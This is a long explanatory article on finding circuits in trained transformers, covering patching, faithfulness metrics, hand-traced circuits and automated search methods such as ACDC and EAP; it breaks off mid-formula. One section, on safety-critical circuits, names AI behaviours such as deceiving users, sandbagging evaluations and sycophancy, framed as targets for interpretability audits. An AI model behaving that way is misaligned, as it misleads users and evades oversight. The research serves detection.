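# Finding All the Critical Circuits in a Trained Neural Network: Methods, Evidence and Limits

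## What a circuit is and what finding all the critical ones would require

A circuit is a part of a trained neural network that carries out an identifiable piece of the network's computation. Developers design the training process, but training sets the network's parameters, of which a large language model has billions, and leaves no record of what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards. Older explanation methods such as saliency maps show which parts of an input influenced an answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the newer field's goal as reconstructing the algorithm that produced the answer. Researchers have explained a fair number of circuits this way, each for one behaviour and mostly in small models, but nobody has produced a complete list of the circuits that matter in a large model.

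### The transformer as a graph

Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and the logits determine each token's probability.

Circuit research still uses the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream by taking a linear projection of it, and writes to the stream by adding its result. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing itself.

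The layers come in two kinds. An attention layer consists of several independent attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result.

Because every component's output is a term in a sum, a researcher can trace what it contributes to any later component, even many layers later. The model can therefore be treated as a computational graph, in which the nodes are components and the edges connect one component's output to another's input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that much of the field has studied, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) adds the token input and the final logits, for a total of 158 nodes. Each node feeds all the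 later ones, and each head has three separate inputs (two determine which positions it attends to, and the third determines what it copies), so even this small model has about 32,000 edges. Researchers can also divide the model more finely, and using single neurons as nodes would give a far larger graph.

A circuit is a subgraph, made of components and the edges between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. A behaviour is a regular pattern in the model's outputs on some set of inputs. For instance, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

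The first definition, in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), used different nodes. It described a circuit as a set of features joined by weighted edges. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's intermediate state, that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image or the gender of a noun. Some neurons represent a single feature, but others are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several. *Zoom In* describes one in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons make a graph hard to read, because a single edge between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

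In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered the superposition hypothesis as an explanation. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which are almost at right angles. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented more than two, with some interference between them. This interference seldom did harm because two features were seldom active at once. The experiment shows that superposition can arise in small networks trained on artificial data. Researchers disagree about how much it hinders the interpretation of real language models. *Language Model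 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes the case in its title for analyzing plain neurons.

### Removing parts and swapping them

Looking at a graph of 32,000 edges does not reveal which of them a behaviour uses. Researchers find out by interfering with the model.

Ablation replaces the contribution of a component or an edge with something else. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the component's average over a reference set of sentences. This removes whatever varies within the set, such as which name a head passes on, and preserves what stays the same, such as the fact that it passes on a name. Resample ablation inserts the value that the component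 takes on some other input. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of the methods that search for circuits.

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the value from a run on a different input, then measures how the output changes. For example, a researcher records the model's internal values on the prompt "the capital of Italy is". She then runs the prompt "the capital of France is" and overwrites the output of one attention head with the recorded Italian value, leaving the rest of the model to compute as usual. If "Rome" gains probability at the expense of "Paris", that head's output carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. If the probabilities don't change, either the head carried no such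 information or another component compensated for the patch. She repeats this for every head and MLP layer, or for single edges, in which case only one receiving component gets the Italian value.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) use this pair of prompts to show that the researcher's choice of contrast limits what patching can find. Both prompts call for the name of a city, so patching between them can locate what makes the model answer Paris rather than Rome, but not what makes it answer with a city at all.

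### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a candidate circuit. Researchers still use the names of these criteria, though not always with their original definitions.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Khadka uses a normalised score that is easy to work through. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two are identical:

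$$f = 1 - \frac{KL}{KL_{\text{cut}}}$$

Here KL is the divergence between the next-token probabilities of the full model and those of the circuit alone, and KL_cut is the same divergence when every edge in the model is cut. A perfect circuit scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. In the example of the capitals, cutting an edge means overwriting it with its value from the Italian prompt, so a model with every edge cut answers "Rome". The numbers below for this example are invented.

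| | Paris | Rome | All other tokens | Divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Circuit alone | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.038 |
| Every edge cut | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.456 |

The score is 1 − 0.038/1.456, or about 0.97, even though the circuit gives "Rome" twice the probability that the full model does. The score is high largely because cutting every edge moves the output so far from the full model's. If cutting every edge had instead left Paris and Rome at 0.40 each, KL_cut would be 0.347, and a circuit with the same output would score 0.89. In real experiments, one of Khadka's circuits for choosing a pronoun in GPT-2 small scores 0.995 with 390 edges, about 1% of the graph, while one for naming capitals scores 0.892 with 650.

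Other studies use other scores. Wang and colleagues measured what percentage of the full model's gap in logits between the right name and the wrong one remains when only the circuit runs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this percentage can fall below zero if the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit, or exceed 100 if the circuit favours the right name by a larger gap than the full model does. Readers can therefore learn little from a faithfulness figure unless they know which metric and ablation method produced it.

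A faithful circuit can still leave out backup parts. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits running side by side, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. A search that finds only one of them has found a perfectly faithful circuit but missed half of the mechanism. A complete circuit includes everything the model uses for the behaviour, including backup parts. In their definition, the circuit and the full model must behave alike when a researcher knocks out any set of parts from both. The single circuit fails this test because knocking out all its parts leaves it with nothing, while the full model can still produce the behaviour with the other circuit.

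A thorough check would try every subset of the circuit's parts, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Much current work runs a single check instead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, removes the whole circuit and measures how well the rest of the model does the task. The circuit passes if accuracy is near zero. This check detects the duplicate circuit in the example above, but it can miss a backup that depends on the circuit's early stages, because removing everything at once disables the backup too. Only removing the later part alone would reveal it.

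A circuit is minimal if every part of it is needed. In a model with two parallel circuits, removing any one part changes nothing, so a test that removes parts one at a time would wrongly count them all as unnecessary. Wang and colleagues therefore count a part as needed if removing it matters after some other set of parts has been removed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses "minimality" for a simpler measure, the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit keeps.

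All three criteria apply to one circuit and one behaviour, so a circuit can satisfy them all while the rest of the model remains unexplained. Coverage is a separate quantity, the share of a model's behaviours or computation that a whole set of explanations accounts for.

### Which circuits are critical

A circuit is critical in the performance sense if the model does markedly worse without it, and in the safety sense if it drives behaviour that could do harm. Wang and colleagues use the first sense when they look for pathways "critical to the model's computation", which should cause a large drop in the score when patched. For the second, Sharkey and colleagues list deceiving users, deliberately underperforming on evaluations, and telling users what they already believe. They want to find the mechanisms behind such behaviour because testing only inputs and outputs may not reveal it.

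A circuit's importance to performance can be unrelated to its importance to safety. A circuit that matches brackets in program code may be essential to performance but of no interest to a safety auditor. Conversely, suppose a harmful mechanism is active on one token in a million, and removing it raises the model's prediction error there by 5 units. Averaged over ordinary text, the error rises by 0.000005 units, too little for any practical ranking by importance to detect. Such rarity is normal in language models. Elhage and colleagues remark in the superposition paper that models have learned about people as little known as some of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

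Both senses concern a model that already exists, which separates the search for circuits from attempts to train networks that are easier to read. According to the same paper on superposition, developers can penalise overlapping features during training, which works in toy models but reduces performance, or they can look for features in an ordinary model afterwards, which doesn't reduce performance but is harder in other ways. Some recent work lies between the two. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) further trains a finished model so that the circuit for a chosen behaviour becomes compact. The result may be much easier to study, but it is a circuit of the altered model, so judging the original model requires methods that don't change its weights.

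### The original aim

The field began with the aim of understanding every part of a network. In 2020, Olah and colleagues asked what picture would emerge if people were willing to spend "thousands of hours tracing through every neuron and its connections". In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared the task to turning a compiled program back into source code, though they studied only models with at most two layers and left out the MLP layers. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) still defined the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

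"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) ties this ambition to safety. It describes listing all of a model's features as the most promising route to confidence that the model will never, for example, deliberately deceive. A full list would allow claims about every feature, including those nobody had thought to look for. A footnote adds that a model that represents the world well will also represent deception, because deception is part of the world, so the absence of any deception feature is unlikely and not quite the point. The useful claim would be that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, which requires knowing the circuits as well as the features.

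Olah (2023) called this direction a "north star" in *Interpretability Dreams* and said it had a significant chance of not working. AI laboratories have since turned towards narrower goals.

A January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups, criticizes nearly every step of the standard procedure for finding a circuit. Researchers choose the task, usually one that is simple to define, and have had less success with arbitrary tasks. They divide the model into components that are poor units of analysis. Measured faithfulness is often low, and a circuit that matches the model on average over a dataset can match it badly on individual examples. The fast search methods are approximations, and a search that only tries to preserve performance misses backup components and components that work against the correct answer. Existing automation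 finds the subgraph but doesn't explain what its parts do. The reviewers judged that even fully automating the procedure as it then stood would not give satisfactory explanations.

### Four requirements for a comprehensive method

To justify saying that a search had found every critical circuit in a model, researchers would need suitable units, a way to list behaviours without choosing them in advance, automatic interpretation, and a test for when the list is complete.

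The first step is to choose the units, because a search can find only circuits that those units can express. Attention heads and neurons often serve several purposes at once, and some representations seem to spread over several layers. The main alternative to using heads and neurons as units in 2025 was sparse dictionary learning, in which a separate network learns to re-express a layer's activity as a large set of features, few of them active at a time. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted such a dictionary, with 16 million features, into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A search that uses the dictionary cannot find whatever the dictionary lost. The text used to train a dictionary also affects which features it contains. Dictionaries trained on chat transcripts had good features for the refusal of harmful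 requests, but those trained on general text did not, so a search can miss a mechanism that matters for safety because its dictionary lacks the necessary features.

Listing a model's behaviours without choosing them first would depart from almost all existing practice. The workflow Khadka describes in 2026 still begins with "Choose a behaviour". His own search method is meant to carry over from one behaviour to the next, but it covers nineteen behaviours that he picked in advance. Researchers might hope to find the circuits critical to performance by gradually extending such a list. This is harder for safety, because people can list only the dangers they have already imagined. Sharkey and colleagues suggest learning from the model itself how to divide its behaviour into tasks.

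Interpretation needs to be automated because large language models have millions of neurons and probably many more features, as Olah notes, and each explanation of a circuit has so far taken rounds of guesswork and custom experiments. Language models can already describe neurons and features from the inputs that activate them most, and a second model can score a description by using it to predict when the neuron or feature will be active. But these descriptions can mislead. In one case that Sharkey and colleagues cite, people assigned quite different meanings to the same direction in a language model's activity, depending on which dataset their examples came from. Olah also worries that if AI systems do the interpreting, auditing one system's safety will require trusting another.

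A test of whether the list is complete has to measure how much of the model it covers. The obvious test is to keep only the explained parts of the model, ablate everything else, and measure how much performance remains. In sparse dictionaries, some of the unexplained error can be predicted from the activity that the dictionary was supposed to capture, which suggests that the method misses something systematic. Even a small remainder matters differently for the two kinds of critical circuit. As Olah observes, machine learning normally concerns averages over a distribution of inputs, whereas a claim that a model will never lie covers every input, including those unlike anything in the training data. A model could keep 99.9% of its measured performance with only the explained parts running, and the unexplained parts could still contain the mechanism that an auditor most needed to find.

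## Circuits traced by hand

Researchers traced the best-known early circuits in language models largely by hand in 2022 and 2023. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* divides the procedure into five steps. The researcher chooses a behaviour and a dataset, decides how finely to divide the model, patches components to find those that matter, works out what each one does, and tests whether the resulting subgraph is enough to produce the behaviour. The researcher usually repeats the last three steps several times.

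The dataset consists of paired inputs, like the prompts about France and Italy. The researcher scores each patch with a metric such as the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. Patching shows which components matter but not what they do. For an attention head, she can look at which tokens it attends to, guess its role, and design an experiment that would show whether the guess is wrong.

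### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues built their sentences about Mary and John from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object ("Mary") a higher logit than the subject ("John") in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and the difference averaged 3.56. For contrast, they used matching sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated, so nothing indicated a correct answer.

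A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that remains. The researchers found that the model does something similar. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a technique they introduced to isolate the direct effect of one head on a chosen later component. To measure the effect of head A on head B, they ran the original sentence but replaced A's output with its output on the contrast sentence, held every other head at its original output, and recorded the input that B would receive. They then ran the original sentence again, gave B the recorded input, let everything after B compute as usual, and measured how far the logit difference fell.

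The researchers first measured each head's direct effect on the logits. Three heads late in the network stood out, and all three attended mainly to "Mary". The researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they passed the vectors for many names through each head's copying matrices and checked whether the same name came out among the top five tokens. It did more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name mover heads, then looked for the heads that direct their attention, and continued this way back towards the input. They found 26 heads in seven classes.

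| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same job by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
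| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

The name "Mary" therefore reaches the output in a single step, from its own position to the end of the sentence. The earlier part of the circuit processes "John".

The researchers also tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on which name is repeated or where it first occurred. They patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences that changed one signal and kept the other. Changing the position signal had the larger effect. Reversing it lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, which means the model gave "John" the higher logit, while scrambling the name lowered the difference only to 2.45.

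When run alone, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test, though some barely passed, with an effect of about 1%.

The circuit was weakest on completeness. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They suggest that the model learned to do this because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then compared it with the full model after removing the same heads from both. The logit differences stayed close when the removed heads were random or made up a whole class. But a greedy search, which picked heads to remove one at a time to widen the gap, found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. These sets mixed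 heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what their circuit was missing.

A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. Faithfulness alone would therefore favor the smaller circuit. Removing whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, but the greedy search produced similarly large gaps for both circuits.

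The account also leaves out the MLP layers, which the researchers kept running throughout. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm. Removing all eleven after the first made the model assign the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, so the task depends on them in a way the circuit doesn't explain.

The circuit helped predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model score the wrong name above the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%, while an extra sentence about "John" had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit. Search algorithms have since recovered much of the circuit automatically, and later studies have questioned its scores.

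### Comparing years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The total probability of valid end years (33 to 99 here) exceeded that of invalid ones by 81.7 percentage points on average. For contrast, they changed the start year to 1701, which made the model more likely to predict end years too early for the original sentence.

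In the hand-traced circuit, seven attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, where four MLP layers raise the probability of later years. When only the circuit received the original sentence and everything else received the contrasting one, the probability of later years still exceeded that of earlier years by 72.7 percentage points. Swapping the two inputs changed this margin to −36.6 points.

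The researchers also looked inside one of the four MLP layers. No single one of its 3,072 neurons can compare two years, but the outputs of the ten most important ones, added together, roughly do. The researchers did not determine how the layers make this comparison. The model represents the start years in numerical order. Removing the dimensions that held this order changed little, although the order had looked like part of the explanation.

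The circuit does not match the ability to compare numbers. The model also uses it for sentences about price ranges. But it uses the same circuit for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", and predicts a larger number when the sentence calls for a smaller one. It does not use the circuit for "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would give a right answer. So a list of the model's circuits would not translate directly into a list of what it can do.

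### Modular addition

Researchers came closer to a complete account with a network that does nothing but add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that sums wrap round as hours do on a clock and 60 + 70 gives 17. The network turns each number into an angle, represented by its sine and cosine, and combines the two inputs using identities such as

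$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It then scores each candidate answer *c* approximately as

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \quad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

where the α's are fitted weights. For 60 + 70, the candidate 17 leaves *a* + *b* − *c* = 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency *k*, so all five cosines equal 1. A single frequency would give some wrong answer a cosine of 0.998. Using five separates the answers better, because a wrong answer that does well at one frequency does worse at others.

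The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas of this kind raised the prediction error by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Deleting everything in the logits outside the five frequencies lowered the error by 70%.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that the MLP layer was still a black box in the network that Nanda and colleagues describe as fully reverse engineered. The earlier work had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons turned one into the other. Yip and colleagues explained this step for a close variant with fixed attention, in which each neuron contributes one rectangle to a numerical estimate of the area under a curve. This explanation let them bound the error in the layer's output by examining its weights, without running every input.

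This network is about as favourable a case for tracing a circuit by hand as there could be. It has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could check them all, and it performs one task with a single circuit. Nanda and colleagues add that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that bigger models use more and larger circuits.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same techniques to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. The researchers studied multiple-choice questions, which smaller versions of the model could not handle. A 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 68% for the large one. They examined only how the model gets from the right answer to its letter,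 not how it identifies the right answer.

Finding the components that write the answer worked at the scale of Chinchilla, which has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. Of these components, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct effects in favour of the right letter, and patching those 45 together recovered most of the model's accuracy.

Explaining the heads went less well. The most interesting ones, the "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it. The researchers found that three dimensions were enough to capture how these heads choose a label, and guessed that the dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the same dimensions should work for other labels. When random letters replaced A to D, the dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. When the labels were numbers, the model did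 poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The researchers also sketched the earlier part of the circuit but did not validate all of it, so they had found the last stage of one circuit and explained part of that stage. Later case studies of large models often use learned features as units instead of whole heads.

### Components that recur across tasks

If every behaviour had its own circuit, a full list of circuits would be as long as the list of behaviours. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, argue that such a list would be no more helpful than the model itself. They looked for shared parts by comparing the circuits for the indirect object task and a task about coloured objects. In the second task, the prompt might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the pencil's colour.

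Both circuits were traced in GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small did badly on the colour task. The circuits shared 25 of the 32 most important heads (78%). In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word and then copies one item from a list. The repeated word marks the name to avoid in the name task and the object to look up in the colour task.

GPT-2 Medium named the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Its three inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This gain is weak evidence by itself, because the intervention gave the model information about which colours were wrong. Better evidence is that the mover heads, which the researchers had not altered, attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to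 the right answer, as expected from the indirect object circuit.

Other comparisons found less overlap. Of the 18 components in the same model's greater-than circuit, four also appear in the coloured objects circuit and three in the indirect object circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shares four of its 16 components with both, and all four are heads that copy the answer. The two original tasks also shared fewer heads in larger models. Five of the ten most important heads were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several heads in XL still played the same role in both tasks. Merullo and colleagues chose the coloured objects task after noticing that it seemed to need a similar strategy, so the 78% overlap is probably well above what two arbitrary tasks would share. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites this study and a later one on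 varied indirect object prompts, and concludes that reuse can occur but that researchers should not assume either reuse or its failure in a new setting.

If circuits reuse the same parts, a list of parts could be much shorter than a list of behaviours. A list of circuits would shrink less, because researchers would still have to identify which parts each behaviour combines. A part's role can also change between tasks. Researchers first described induction heads as continuing repeated text, but in the indirect object circuit these heads supply information about position.

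### How researchers choose behaviours

A hand-traced circuit can be strong evidence about a mechanism, because the researcher intervenes on the components instead of only observing them. But the evidence covers only the inputs tested. In three of these four studies, small changes to the inputs gave unexpected results. One change added a second "Mary", another reversed the dates in a sentence, and the third used answer labels other than A to D.

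Researchers also chose behaviours they expected to be able to explain. Wang and colleagues picked their task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". Hanna, Liu and Variengien designed a simple task to suit a weak model, and excluded years the model reads as a single token. Lieberum and colleagues kept to six subjects in which Chinchilla did particularly well, assuming this would make the circuit easier to find. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used six tasks simple enough for GPT-2 small and left out others that were too hard. More recently, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to the indirect object task because it has "the right shape", with a one-token answer, controlled templates and earlier findings to compare against.

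These choices are sensible for developing a method, but researchers can learn almost nothing from the results about what share of a model's behaviours they can explain. They could succeed on a few selected tasks whether that share was close to 100% or close to zero. To estimate it, they would have to sample behaviours without regard to how easy they look, try to explain each one and count the failures. The problem is probably worse for circuits that are critical for safety, because deceiving a user rarely comes down to a single token or has a matching prompt that differs by one word.

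## Automated search for the circuit behind a chosen behaviour

The most repetitive part of tracing a circuit by hand is patching components and edges to find out which matter. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and testing each one requires another run of the model. Since 2023, researchers have developed algorithms that automate this step. A person chooses the behaviour and supplies the data and a metric, and the algorithm returns a subgraph. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate an edge's importance and whether they evaluate edges separately or together. None of them is guaranteed to find the smallest faithful circuit.

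### Testing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known of these algorithms, ACDC, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It works backwards from the output:

1. Begin with the whole graph and a threshold, which is the largest change in the output that the researcher is willing to ignore.
2. Take the component closest to the output whose incoming edges remain untested.
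3. Overwrite one of these edges with its value on the contrasting prompt, run the model, and measure how much the output changes.
4. If the change is below the threshold, leave the edge overwritten for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
5. Continue until the search reaches the input. The edges that remain intact form the circuit.

Because the cuts accumulate, each test depends on the earlier ones. Suppose two edges carry the same signal and either is enough for the behaviour. Cutting the first changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. Cutting the second would now destroy the behaviour, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit is faithful but lacks the backup, and the order of testing determines which edge ACDC keeps.

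Conmy and colleagues reported that ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges for the task of comparing years, and that earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Khadka later re-ran ACDC on ten behaviours in GPT-2 small. He tried three thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01 and chose the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.9 on his normalised measure of faithfulness. The circuit for comparing years had 84 edges and took 4,383 runs of the model to find. The circuit for the indirect object task had 211 edges and took 11,918 runs. The circuit for docstring completion, in which the model predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, had 502 edges and took 19,940 runs. For naming capitals, ACDC's best circuit scored only 0.72. A different threshold, metric or dataset can change the size of the circuit, so the counts of 68 and 84 edges do not conflict.

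### Estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced thousands of runs with an estimate from calculus. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives the edge from component *u* to component *v* the score

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}$$

Here *z* and *z′* are the outputs of *u* on the original and contrasting prompts, and *M* is the metric. The last term is the gradient, which measures how fast the metric changes as the input to *v* changes. The score is therefore the size of the change that patching would make, multiplied by the metric's sensitivity to it.

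To score the edges, a researcher runs the model once on each prompt in a pair and stores every component's output. She then runs one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, to get the sensitivity at every component's input. An edge's score is the change in the sender's output between the two prompts, multiplied by the receiver's sensitivity. She averages the scores over many pairs, sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps as many of the top edges as she wants. Each pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has.

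Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks, treating hand-traced circuits as the right answers. At a range of circuit sizes, they measured the share of hand-traced edges each method recovered and the share of other edges it included. EAP did best on two tasks and ACDC on the third. On the indirect object task, only six edges with an absolute score above 0.25 lay outside the hand-traced circuit. The comparison is only as reliable as the hand-traced circuits, and Wang and colleagues had already found that the circuit they had traced was incomplete.

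EAP did well even though its scores were poor estimates of the true effect of patching each edge. In the docstring task, the model was small enough for the researchers to patch every edge and measure these effects directly. The EAP scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to make edges look about twice as important as they were. A rough score can still separate the edges that matter from the thousands that don't, which may explain the good results. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave a better circuit than EAP alone.

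### When the gradient misleads

EAP extrapolates linearly from the metric's gradient on the original prompt, which fails badly when a component's effect has levelled off. Suppose the metric is min(*z*, 1), where *z* is the value an edge carries, and *z* is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting prompt. Patching the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. But the metric is flat at *z* = 2, so the gradient is 0 and EAP gives the edge a score of (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, the same as an edge with no effect.

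Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient at several points on the way from one prompt to the other. They use five points, which in this example gives:

| Value of *z* | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of min(*z*, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.4, so the score is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8. With more points, the average approaches 0.5 because the gradient is 1 along half the path, so the score approaches the true effect of −1.

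In a real model, EAP-IG blends the vectors that represent the two prompts' tokens, runs the model on each blend, and takes the gradients from those runs. The value *z* on any one edge may then follow a curved path instead of a straight line, so the result is no longer exact even with many points. A slower variant blends the components' outputs instead, and its running time grows with the number of layers.

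Averaging also allows KL divergence to be used as the metric, because the gradient is not zero on the blended prompts. EAP would give every edge a score of 0, since the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, its minimum, and the gradient there is therefore zero.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including making a verb agree with its subject and naming the category a word belongs to. They compared circuits by faithfulness instead of by overlap with earlier circuits. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task, and more faithful on many. On some tasks, circuits chosen by the true patching effects were more faithful than those from either method. Hanna and colleagues also found that two circuits can each share most of their components with a reference circuit and still differ in faithfulness, which weakens overlap comparisons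 like the one Syed and colleagues made.

In Khadka's later tests, EAP-IG worked less well on some behaviours than on others. For comparing years, choosing gendered pronouns and completing acronyms, it found circuits of about 100 edges that scored above 0.9. The indirect object task took 1,000 edges, nearly five times as many as ACDC needed. Two of the ten behaviours fell short of 0.9 even with 3,000 edges, and which two depended on whether the metric was logit difference or KL divergence.

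### Learning which edges to keep

EAP, EAP-IG and plain patching all score each edge as if the rest of the model were intact. If two edges carry the same signal, patching either one changes nothing, so both get a low score and the circuit may leave out both. Another group of methods avoids this by choosing the edges together.

These methods give every edge a number *i* between 0 and 1, called a mask. The receiving component then gets a mixture of the edge's two values:

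$$i \, z_u + (1 - i) \, z'_u$$

Each edge has a mask between 0 and 1. An edge with a mask of 1 works normally, and one with a mask of 0 carries only its value from the contrasting prompt. The researcher freezes the model's weights and trains the masks by gradient descent to keep the output close to the full model's while keeping as few edges as possible, then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. If two edges duplicate each other, removing both would change the output, but one is enough to preserve it, so training still tends to remove the backup.

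*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) developed a method of this kind and applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. This was a large increase in scale for automated search, but the search there covered only one chosen task, posed either with written instructions or with worked examples. The circuits for the two versions overlapped substantially, and each roughly matched the full model's performance while keeping less than 0.04% of its edges.

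### A common benchmark

Papers that introduced search methods usually tested them on their own tasks and metrics, which made the results hard to compare. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), sets common tests for four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The tasks are the indirect object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions. The benchmark fixes the contrasting prompt for each example and uses a private test set for final scoring.

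The benchmark first measures the faithfulness of a circuit *C* as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

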